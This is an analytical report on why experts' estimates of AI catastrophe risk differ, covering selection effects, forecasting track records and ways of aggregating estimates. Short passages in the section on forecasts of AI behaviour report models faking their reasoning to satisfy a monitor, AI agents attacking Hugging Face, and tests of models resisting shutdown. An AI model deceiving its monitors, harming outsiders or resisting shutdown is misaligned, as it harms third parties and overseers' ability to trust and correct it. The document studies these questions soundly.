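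Money seems to have less effect on estimates than either side's critics suggest. Industry researchers have more to lose than academics if the public turns against AI, yet both groups gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions in the 2023 survey. In Bensinger's poll, OpenAI staff gave a median of 26% on the question about AI not doing what its deployers intended, the same as everyone who named an employer other than MIRI. The five people from MIRI gave a median of 70%. These groups are tiny, but a person's intellectual tradition mattered far more than whether they worked for an AI company. Whether MIRI persuades its staff or hires people who already agree is a smaller version of this report's question about self-selection.

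Social pressure probably pushes the two groups' estimates apart. Safety researchers work among people who take catastrophe seriously, while machine learning researchers have mostly worked among people who don't. If social pressure added 0.3 to safety researchers' log-odds and subtracted 0.3 from machine learning researchers', it would account for about a third of the difference between their medians of 25% and 5%. Without it, the medians would be about 20% and 7%. Nobody has measured either effect, so these figures only illustrate what modest pressure could do.

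Within the safety field, it is less certain which way these pressures push estimates. Friends, mentors and respected colleagues probably push private estimates up, while company reviews and fear of ridicule push public statements down. Surveyors could measure the effect on public statements by asking a random half of safety researchers to answer under their own names and the rest anonymously. To measure the effect on private estimates, they would need to follow researchers who change jobs and see whether their estimates fall after they leave a safety non-profit for a university department where few colleagues share their fears.

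## Have the more worried groups forecast AI better?

A group's forecasts can be checked against events, whatever pushes its estimates up or down. An estimate of extinction by 2100 can't be scored in time to act on the result. But superforecasters, AI experts, machine learning authors and people who work on AI risk have all made shorter-range forecasts, and many of those can now be scored. If the most worried people had also been the most accurate, that would be a reason to trust their judgment, however they came to the subject.

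### Four AI milestones from the 2022 tournament

The cleanest comparison comes from the persuasion tournament in which superforecasters gave AI extinction a median probability of 0.38% and AI experts gave it 3%. Both groups answered the same questions in the same months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and four of those are about AI achievements. Three concern scores on MATH (a set of competition math problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The fourth concerns winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

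| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts underestimated it less. The experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters.

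The likelihood ratios in the last column multiply to about 65, but the four results are far from independent. All four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. Counting it once gives a ratio of about 3 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress.

The experts' advantage over superforecasters also disappears in climate technology. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts look better on AI and worse on climate technology. This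 pattern would be expected if people tend to be optimistic about the technology they chose to study.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate individuals had higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. If all 169 participants had answered, a correlation of only about 0.15 would have been statistically significant, so a strong relationship is unlikely. But the accuracy scores mixed AI with hydrogen, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so a person could forecast AI well and still get a mediocre overall score. A correlation based on the AI questions alone would be a better test.

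More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### Other forecasts of the speed of progress

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both forecast scores that were too low, and the superforecasters' errors were the largest. By the second year the machine learning researchers had corrected much of their error, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The best forecasts came from Steinhardt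 himself and from the crowd on the forecasting platform Metaculus, so knowledge of the field helped but wasn't the only way to forecast accurately.

The broadest recent comparison is by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and has argued for years that AI is dangerous and deserves more attention, so he has a stake in the answer. He looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Todd suggests that when leaders promised something in six months, people who expected it in six to 18 months would have forecast well.

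Much of his evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which he joined in August 2025. He was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most of its members but still underestimated how fast AI would improve. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. The institute's account of the panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, supports Todd's picture of the superforecasters. Only the most optimistic quarter of them expected AI to score 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

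"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined another survey, from around the end of 2024. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also close on several other tests, although it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the forecast was too high, at 88% against an actual 81%.

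That survey's success on FrontierMath was due in large part to timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and o3 scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already higher than the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. A few weeks of news apparently mattered more than any difference in expertise, so it is risky to compare groups that answered at different times.

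Todd's kind verdict on company leaders also depends on which of their statements one counts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website's tally of prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as failures:

- Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
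- Elon Musk had expected an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site lists the most attention-getting predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and a forecast that comes true a year late still counts as a miss. But all four men have warned that AI could be catastrophic, so public misses by worried people are not hard to find. Hinton's missed prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because he made it years before he became alarmed.

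Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

### A Millennium Prize problem, 24 years early

The 2023 survey of machine learning authors included a question about mathematics that can be scored. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within 27 years, or by about 2050. It gave AI the same chance of proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal within 22 years.

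On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each logical step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day independent mathematicians reported that every step had passed several checking programs. In September OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids.

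The Riemann proof does not exactly fit the survey's wording, because Alpöge helped. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the work away from an easier case and towards one that might allow a combination of two ideas, and that Claude supplied a key step near the end of the proof. But the survey required only that a leading lab could do the task within a year if it chose to, which would put the date before the announcement. The list of eligible problems was also much longer than the seven Millennium problems, and Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. However strictly one reads the wording, the forecast was more than two decades too late.

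Even with a median that far off, the authors could still have given an early solution some chance. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a 50% chance over 27 years would imply about 7% in the first three. The authors' forecast for high-level machine intelligence had roughly this shape, with 10% after four years and 50% after 24. So their forecast implied a chance of roughly 7% that a solution would come as early as it did. Todd did no better, giving AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

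AI researchers don't seem to have learned much from the following year, either. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them whose median date for a problem of this kind was about 2054. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, even that implies less than a 10% chance by November 2026, for an easier task. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

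This failure is limited evidence about how worry relates to forecasting accuracy. Machine learning authors are far more worried than superforecasters but less worried than safety researchers, for whom there is no matching 2023 forecast. A comparison within the survey would be more informative. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the anonymous answers, so anyone could check whether respondents with high extinction estimates also gave earlier dates for mathematics. The result would be rough because each task drew only about 250 estimates.

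### AI 2027 against events

The most detailed forecast by worried people is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its creators included numerical predictions so that they could check them later. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead takes about a year and a half. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about 75%, and Todd puts it at 70–90%.

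Some of the scenario's forecasts were too high and others too low. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. It also overestimated how quickly OpenAI's market value would grow and how much AI was speeding up AI research. Most of its descriptions were accurate, including one of AI agents that looked impressive in demonstrations but were unreliable in practice and had trouble attracting users.

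Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, so they had every chance to be generous. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse measure than averaging over categories of predictions, which gave the lower figure they used. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had shared with the scenario. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at only 66% of the pace shown in that graph, though it matched the trajectory they had intended to show.

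The group's most recent surprise was in the opposite direction. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

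METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and near the bottom of that range the lead over the scenario could disappear. The new forecast for 2027 also can't be fully checked until the year is over. But the group predicted progress that was too fast for 2025 and then too slow for late 2026, so it is not simply predicting the earliest date it can think of.

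The AI Futures Project's record is good, but a reader who trusts it because of that record is picking a forecaster after seeing the results. Thousands of people made public forecasts about AI in 2025, and some would have come close by luck. Anyone who always expects rapid progress will also look skilled when progress is rapid, just as someone who always expects shares to rise looks skilled in a rising market.

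### From speed to catastrophe

A good record of predicting how fast AI test scores rise supports the premise that AI will become extremely capable. It bears only indirectly on whether AI systems will pick up dangerous aims that people fail to correct, in that rapid progress leaves less time to find and fix mistakes. Similarly, someone who correctly predicted in 1940 how soon physicists would build an atomic bomb would not necessarily have known whether a nuclear war would follow.

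Machine learning authors might barely change their risk estimates if they corrected their mistake about the speed of AI progress. They gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence would exist, so an author who learns that it will arrive in 2030 instead of 2047 can consistently keep the same estimate.

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate defended their low estimates partly by arguing that the world usually changes slowly. The speed of AI progress since 2023 counts against that reasoning, but the economy has so far changed about as slowly as they would have expected. They can therefore still argue that a machine that proves theorems is a long way from one that could take over the world. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters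 had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

Even if skill at forecasting the speed of AI progress carries over to forecasting catastrophe, the record of the tournament's experts can't justify the safety leaders' 25% estimate, because the experts themselves put the risk at 3%. A reader who trusted the tournament's two groups equally at first would average the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% to get 1.7%. If she counts the four AI milestones as one surprise that favours the experts by three to one, she should give them three-quarters of her trust, which raises her estimate to 2.3%. If she ignores the superforecasters completely, it rises to 3%.

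The safety leaders' own dated forecast, an even chance of AGI by 2033, has yet to come due.

### Forecasts about how AI systems behave

Forecasts about misbehaviour would be a better test than forecasts about exam scores, but far fewer of them are checkable. In the best-known one, a version of instrumental convergence, Stuart Russell argued in 2014 that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. He gave no date and did not say how capable is sufficient, so if a system lets people switch it off, a defender can say that it isn't capable enough yet.

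Russell's prediction would also do little to show which group forecasts better if it came true, because the safety researchers and academics in Field's survey gave similar answers about it. They disagreed about whether humans can always turn off such a system. If a company wanted to stop a system and couldn't, that would therefore favour the safety researchers much more than an experiment in which a model tries to avoid shutdown and fails.

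Some less worried people have made predictions that now look doubtful. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave a prize to an essay that put the chance of AI learning deception by default below 1%. Three years later, Mills's sources described internal models that faked their reasoning to satisfy a monitor. That is deception in the ordinary sense, though a model can fake an explanation without having any long-term plan. Some of Gates's interviewees expected developers to catch such problems before release. They have done better, since the companies did find the problems in internal tests, but the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face shows that outsiders can be harmed anyway.

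Early writers on AI risk also predicted that an AI would hide its plans until it could carry them out, which looks doubtful. The systems of 2026 have instead misbehaved often and clumsily, long before they could take over anything. This fits the prediction poorly, although a later system might still hide its aims better.

A few questions with set dates are still open. In 2023 AI Impacts asked machine learning authors whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 will be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. Forty per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely and 20% thought it likely or very likely, though the published shares add up to only 80%. The survey from around the end of 2024 asked whether OpenAI's ratings of its models in four categories of risk would rise within a year. Those ratings mostly measure what a model could do, so this question is also about capability.

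Surveyors could ask safety researchers, machine learning authors and superforecasters for the probability of the same specific failures. Suppose safety researchers gave a 30% chance that some company will lose control of an AI system for more than a day before the end of 2028, and machine learning authors gave 10%. If it happened, the result would favour the safety researchers by three to one. If it didn't, the result would favour the machine learning authors by only nine to seven. If both groups gave the same forecasts for other, independent failures, it would take five that didn't happen to outweigh one that did. A fair comparison would need dozens of such questions, all written before anyone knew the answers.

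## What the wide spread among safety researchers implies

Safety researchers disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with machine learning researchers. In the 2026 survey of 59 safety leaders, the least worried quarter put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 14% or less, and the most worried quarter put it at 50% or more. The odds at 50% are about six times the odds at 14%, which is also roughly the ratio between the odds at the leaders' median of 25% and at the machine learning authors' 5%.

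The leaders' answers averaged 34.1%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. A newcomer who adopted a randomly chosen leader's estimate would have about an even chance of being outside the range from 14% to 50%.

### Where the disagreement lies

Some of the disagreement is between organisations. On Bensinger's 2021 question about AI systems that do not do what their deployers intended, the five respondents from MIRI averaged 80%, while those from OpenAI averaged about 21%. The MIRI median was 70%, so all five must have answered at least 60%. The MIRI respondents mostly agreed with each other and were far from everyone else. Among the 27 people who named an employer, the gap between MIRI's average and the average of the rest would alone produce a standard deviation of about 20 points.

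Both groups are tiny, and the 17 respondents who named no employer may have included people from either organisation.

Individuals differed even more. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* includes comments from one person who answered 98% and 96% to the two questions and another who answered 1.9% and 2%. The second person put the chance that humans achieve AGI at about 94%, so their low answers did not come from doubting that AGI was possible.

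*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from prominent people that range almost as widely: 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95% from Yudkowsky, over 80% from Hendrycks, 50% from Karnofsky and 46% from Christiano. Christiano's 46% is compatible with the roughly 10% he gave in November 2026, which covered only one year. Sources can also report the same person's estimate differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives Yampolskiy's as 99%, which is odds of 99 to 1 rather than the 999 to 1 implied by 99.9%.

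Different readings of Bensinger's questions explain some of the range. One person answered 56% to the question about deployers' intentions but would have said 38% on a literal reading, since the people deploying an AI may themselves want something bad. Another answered 96% but would have said 85% if the question excluded cases where careless deployers got what they should have expected. Bensinger would call the loss of 10% of humanity's potential an existential catastrophe, while others in the discussion followed the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses the term only when very little of that potential remains. These differences can move an answer by 10 or 20 points, and sometimes more, but they can't plausibly explain the gap between an answer of 2% and one of 96%.

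There are real disagreements too. In its eight-week debate, the Forecasting Research Institute found that worried and sceptical participants differed mainly on how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. If a catastrophe requires the bad answer on all four, modest differences on each produce a large difference in the overall risk. A 61% chance of each bad answer gives a 14% chance of catastrophe, while an 84% chance of each gives 50%. The middle half of safety leaders' estimates runs from 14% to 50%.

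### How far off the typical estimate must be

Suppose the safety leaders all have the same evidence and understand the question the same way, and the evidence supports one best probability, *t*. Nobody knows *t*, but the spread of the answers still sets a minimum on how wrong the leaders are.

Call one person's estimate *p* and the group's mean *m*. That person's error is:

p − t = (p − m) + (m − t)

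Squaring both sides gives:

(p − t)² = (p − m)² + 2(p − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average this over everyone in the group. The middle term disappears, because the distances above and below the mean cancel out. This leaves:

average squared error = variance + (m − t)²

The variance is the standard deviation squared, and the last term is the squared error of the group's mean. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to AI forecasters and credits it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.

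For the safety leaders, the variance is 24.2², or about 586. The last term can't be negative, so the average squared error is at least 586, whatever *t* is. Its square root, the root-mean-square error, is therefore at least 24 points. It is that low only if the best probability equals the mean of 34.1%. The error is 26 points if the best probability is 25%, 38 points if it is 5%, and 35 points if it is 60%.

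The same identity holds if *t* is the actual outcome, with 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for none. If there is no catastrophe, the squared error of the mean would be 0.12, compared with an average of 0.17 for the individual leaders. If there is a catastrophe, the figures would be 0.43 and 0.49. In either case, someone who used the group's mean would do better, on average, than someone who used the estimate of a leader picked at random.

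*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that a group with more disagreement doesn't necessarily have a more accurate average. Suppose the best probability is 10%. If everyone in one group answers 34%, and the answers in another are scattered around an average of 34%, both averages are off by 24 points. The second group's average looks good only in comparison with its members' individual answers, which the scatter makes less accurate overall.

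The minimum of 24 points depends on the assumption that everyone has the same evidence. Suppose two leaders would both estimate the risk at 14% from public evidence alone, but one has watched a company fail to control its strongest model. If that observation had a likelihood ratio of 6, her estimate should be about 50%. Given what they each know, neither would have made an error. Some philosophers also think that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable probability, in which case there is no single *t* to measure errors against.

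Differences in how respondents read the question also weaken the result. If these differences account for half of the variance and are independent of people's real disagreements, the minimum error falls to 17 points, which is still large for a group whose median estimate is 25%.

### Three ways to combine the answers

Combining a group's estimates into a single number requires choosing a rule, and the choice can change the result a great deal. In the earlier example of five people, the median answer is 10% and the mean is 27.2%. A third rule, which forecasters call the geometric mean of odds, averages the log-odds of the five answers and converts the result back into a probability, giving 15.7%.

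The table shows what happens when one of the five changes an answer.

| Answers | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 90% | 10% | 15.7% | 27.2% |
| Lowest answer becomes 0.1% | 10% | 10.5% | 27.0% |
| Highest answer becomes 99% | 10% | 23.2% | 29.0% |
| Highest answer becomes 99.9% | 10% | 32.4% | 29.2% |

None of these changes affects the median. The mean barely moves when someone goes from 1% to 0.1%, even though that person's risk estimate has fallen tenfold. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers at both ends. If the fifth person were Yampolskiy, it would give a group estimate of 23% if he were quoted as saying 99%, and 32% if he were quoted as saying 99.9%.

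*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for taking the mean of the experts' probabilities. If one expert is right, the others add no information, and nobody knows which one is right, the mean is the correct answer. Averaging log odds can also produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

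The main argument for the geometric mean is its record on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, where its average squared error was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. This is useful evidence about ordinary forecasting questions. But an extreme answer on Metaculus often comes from someone who has just seen decisive news, and nobody knows whether extreme answers about extinction are based on comparable information.

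For the safety leaders, the geometric mean of odds probably falls between the median and the mean, though calculating it would require the individual answers. The mean seems the better choice if the leaders hold incompatible theories of how AI will develop and one of those theories is roughly right. It also suits decisions, because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability. The median is safer if a few people answered carelessly or to make a point.

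None of these rules is right when people have independent evidence. Suppose two researchers both start at 5%, study entirely different evidence and both reach 25%. Each one's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6.3. Someone who learns of both findings should multiply the starting odds by 6.3 twice, which gives 68%. If the researchers had studied the same evidence, the answer would stay at 25%. The amount of overlap in safety researchers' evidence can therefore matter more than the choice of average.

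### Errors that everyone shares

Combining estimates reduces only the errors that differ between people. Suppose all five people in the example make the same mistake, which doubles the odds each of them gives. The median rises from 10% to 18%, the geometric mean of odds from 16% to 27%, and the mean from 27% to 34%. No one could detect the mistake from the five answers, and asking more people who make it wouldn't help.

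Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how little a large group can achieve when its members have similar biases. If the biases of *k* people have a correlation of *r*, averaging their judgments removes as much bias as averaging this number of independent people:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Twelve people whose estimates have a correlation of 0.9 provide only as much information as 1.1 independent people. Their random errors still cancel, so their average is more consistent than one person's estimate but almost as biased. With a correlation of 0.5, the 59 safety leaders would provide as much information as about two independent people. Nobody has measured the leaders' correlation, but many of them have read the same books and worked with the same colleagues. The formula also leaves out any bias shared by the whole population, which would remain even if the correlation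 were zero.

Experiments with AI forecasters suggest that groups forecast better when their members have different evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had panels of language models discuss real prediction-market questions. When every model read the same documents, the panel often converged on the same wrong answer. Accuracy improved when each model had some documents the others had not seen and the models exchanged arguments. Without those private documents, most of the benefit of discussion disappeared. The experimenters could control what each model read, whereas safety researchers mostly choose their own reading and tend to choose the same things.

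One extra survey question could reveal part of the problem. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a correction for crowd averages that count the same shared information too many times. Surveyors ask each person for an estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. The corrected figure is three times the average estimate minus twice the average guess. If safety leaders' estimates averaged 34% and their guesses averaged 30%, the corrected figure would be 42%. If their guesses averaged 38%, it would be 26%.

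The reasoning behind the correction is that people use shared information when they guess what others think, so the difference between their own estimates and those guesses reflects what they know privately. The correction can't help if the private reasoning is also wrong, for instance because everyone has misunderstood how training shapes an AI system's aims.

### Does the spread look like selection or evidence?

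Selection and evidence can both produce a median estimate of 25%, but the spread around it may differ. In the sorting model, estimates in the wider population have a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, and only people with estimates above 10% enter the safety field. The entrants' estimates therefore cluster just above 10%, with none below it.

The alternative is that nobody self-selects, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6.3 raises everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Someone who started with a very low estimate, such as 0.5%, would still reach only 3%.

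The table compares both predictions with the Summit answers. Its last column combines the two explanations by assuming that people enter the field if their risk estimate is above 2% and then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.8.

| | Summit answers | Sorting only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Middle half | 14–50% | 16–44% | 8–56% | 12–50% |
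| Standard deviation | 24 points | 21 points | 29 points | 25 points |
| Share of answers below 5% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Share of answers at 70% or above | 15% | 8% | 17% | 12% |

The lack of low answers fits sorting much better than evidence. If evidence alone were responsible, about 10 of the 59 leaders should have answered below 5%, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 100,000. But the high answers fit evidence better. Nine leaders answered 70% or more, while sorting predicts about five and evidence about ten. At least one leader also answered 5%, which a strict threshold of 10% rules out.

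The combination fits best, though a model with two adjustable inputs should fit well. Other combinations do nearly as well. If the population's standard deviation is 1.5, a threshold of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 4.9 give a middle half of 13% to 46%, with a lowest answer just under 5%. In log-odds, the likelihood ratio accounts for a little over half of the rise from 5% to 25% in the first combination and most of it in the second. We can't tell from the survey which is closer to the truth. The part of the rise attributed to evidence in these models could also come from deference or social pressure, which would move people's estimates in the same way.

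Selection can also be gradual, with no threshold. Gradual selection moves the whole bell curve upwards without changing its width, so it predicts the same answers as the evidence model, including 18% of people giving estimates below 5%. The missing low answers are therefore evidence of a cut-off at the bottom, but gradual selection could still have produced some of the rise above it.

That cut-off may come from the Summit's guest list. Someone who works on AI safety but puts the risk at 1% seems unlikely to be invited to a small meeting of leaders on existential risk, or to accept. Bensinger sent his poll more widely within several organisations, and one respondent answered 2%. His question was different, but the answer shows that some people in the field had low estimates.

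The sample is also small. Even if the sorting model were exactly right, the cutoff for the most worried quarter would vary between groups of 59, often falling anywhere from 38% to 51%. The observed cutoff of 50% is within that range.

Learning might also narrow the spread, since colleagues who discuss the evidence for years can settle some of their disagreements. The standard deviation in log-odds would have to fall from 2 to about 1.35 to match the range of the middle half of the leaders' estimates. Even then, a bell curve centred on 25% would put about five of the 59 leaders below 5%, and the chance of finding none there would be about 1 in 200. Narrowing can therefore explain the middle of the distribution, but a filter or an unusual sample is still needed to explain why no leader answered below 5%.

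A better comparison would use everyone who works in the field, including junior staff and people who have recently left. The cut-off would be specific to the Summit if many of them gave estimates below 5%, and common to the whole field if almost none did.

### Conformity and shared evidence

The wide spread of estimates is good evidence against strong conformity across the whole field. A quarter of the leaders gave estimates of 14% or less, and another quarter gave 50% or more. If social pressure pushed everyone towards an approved number, their estimates would be closer together.

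The wide spread is much weaker evidence against conformity within smaller circles than across the whole field. MIRI's five respondents all gave high answers, and other groups may have their own normal range. If people defer to colleagues who disagree with each other, their own estimates will differ too, and the overall spread will stay wide. Researchers could compare the variation within circles with the variation between them if a survey recorded respondents' employers and mentors.

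Only very strong evidence would make experts agree, so sceptics cannot conclude from the same spread that the evidence for danger must be weak. In the sorting model's population, the middle half of estimates runs from about 1% to 17%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6.3 would move that range to 8–56%, so people would appear to disagree more, although their log-odds would be just as far apart.

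Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would instead move the middle half of estimates to between 93% and 99.5%, and most people would agree that catastrophe was coming. Equally strong evidence of safety would leave nearly everyone close to zero. The leaders' answers fit neither pattern, so they have probably not all seen and accepted decisive evidence in either direction. However, a wide spread is compatible with moderate evidence that is strong enough to explain the gap with machine learning researchers.

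For the same reason, a narrower spread in a future survey would not necessarily mean that the field had learned something. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) uses the error identity to separate changes in a group's average from changes in its members' disagreement. Suppose the best probability is 10%, and discussion halves the leaders' standard deviation while raising their mean from 34% to 40%. The root-mean-square error would fall from 34 points to 32, so the typical leader would be slightly closer to 10% even though the group's average had moved further from it.

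Discussion is most likely to go wrong in this way when people start with the same bias. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) reports an experiment on how groups gather information. Participants made larger errors when their group started with a stronger shared bias, even after the analysis accounted for their own starting bias. The shared bias also made them give more weight to their peers' views.

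One reader of Bensinger's results suggested asking each researcher for one estimate based only on their own reasoning and another that also takes other people's opinions into account. The reader expected the second set of estimates to vary less. The difference between the two spreads would show how much of the field's agreement comes from deference, and the first set would be better for checking what the self-selection and evidence explanations predict.
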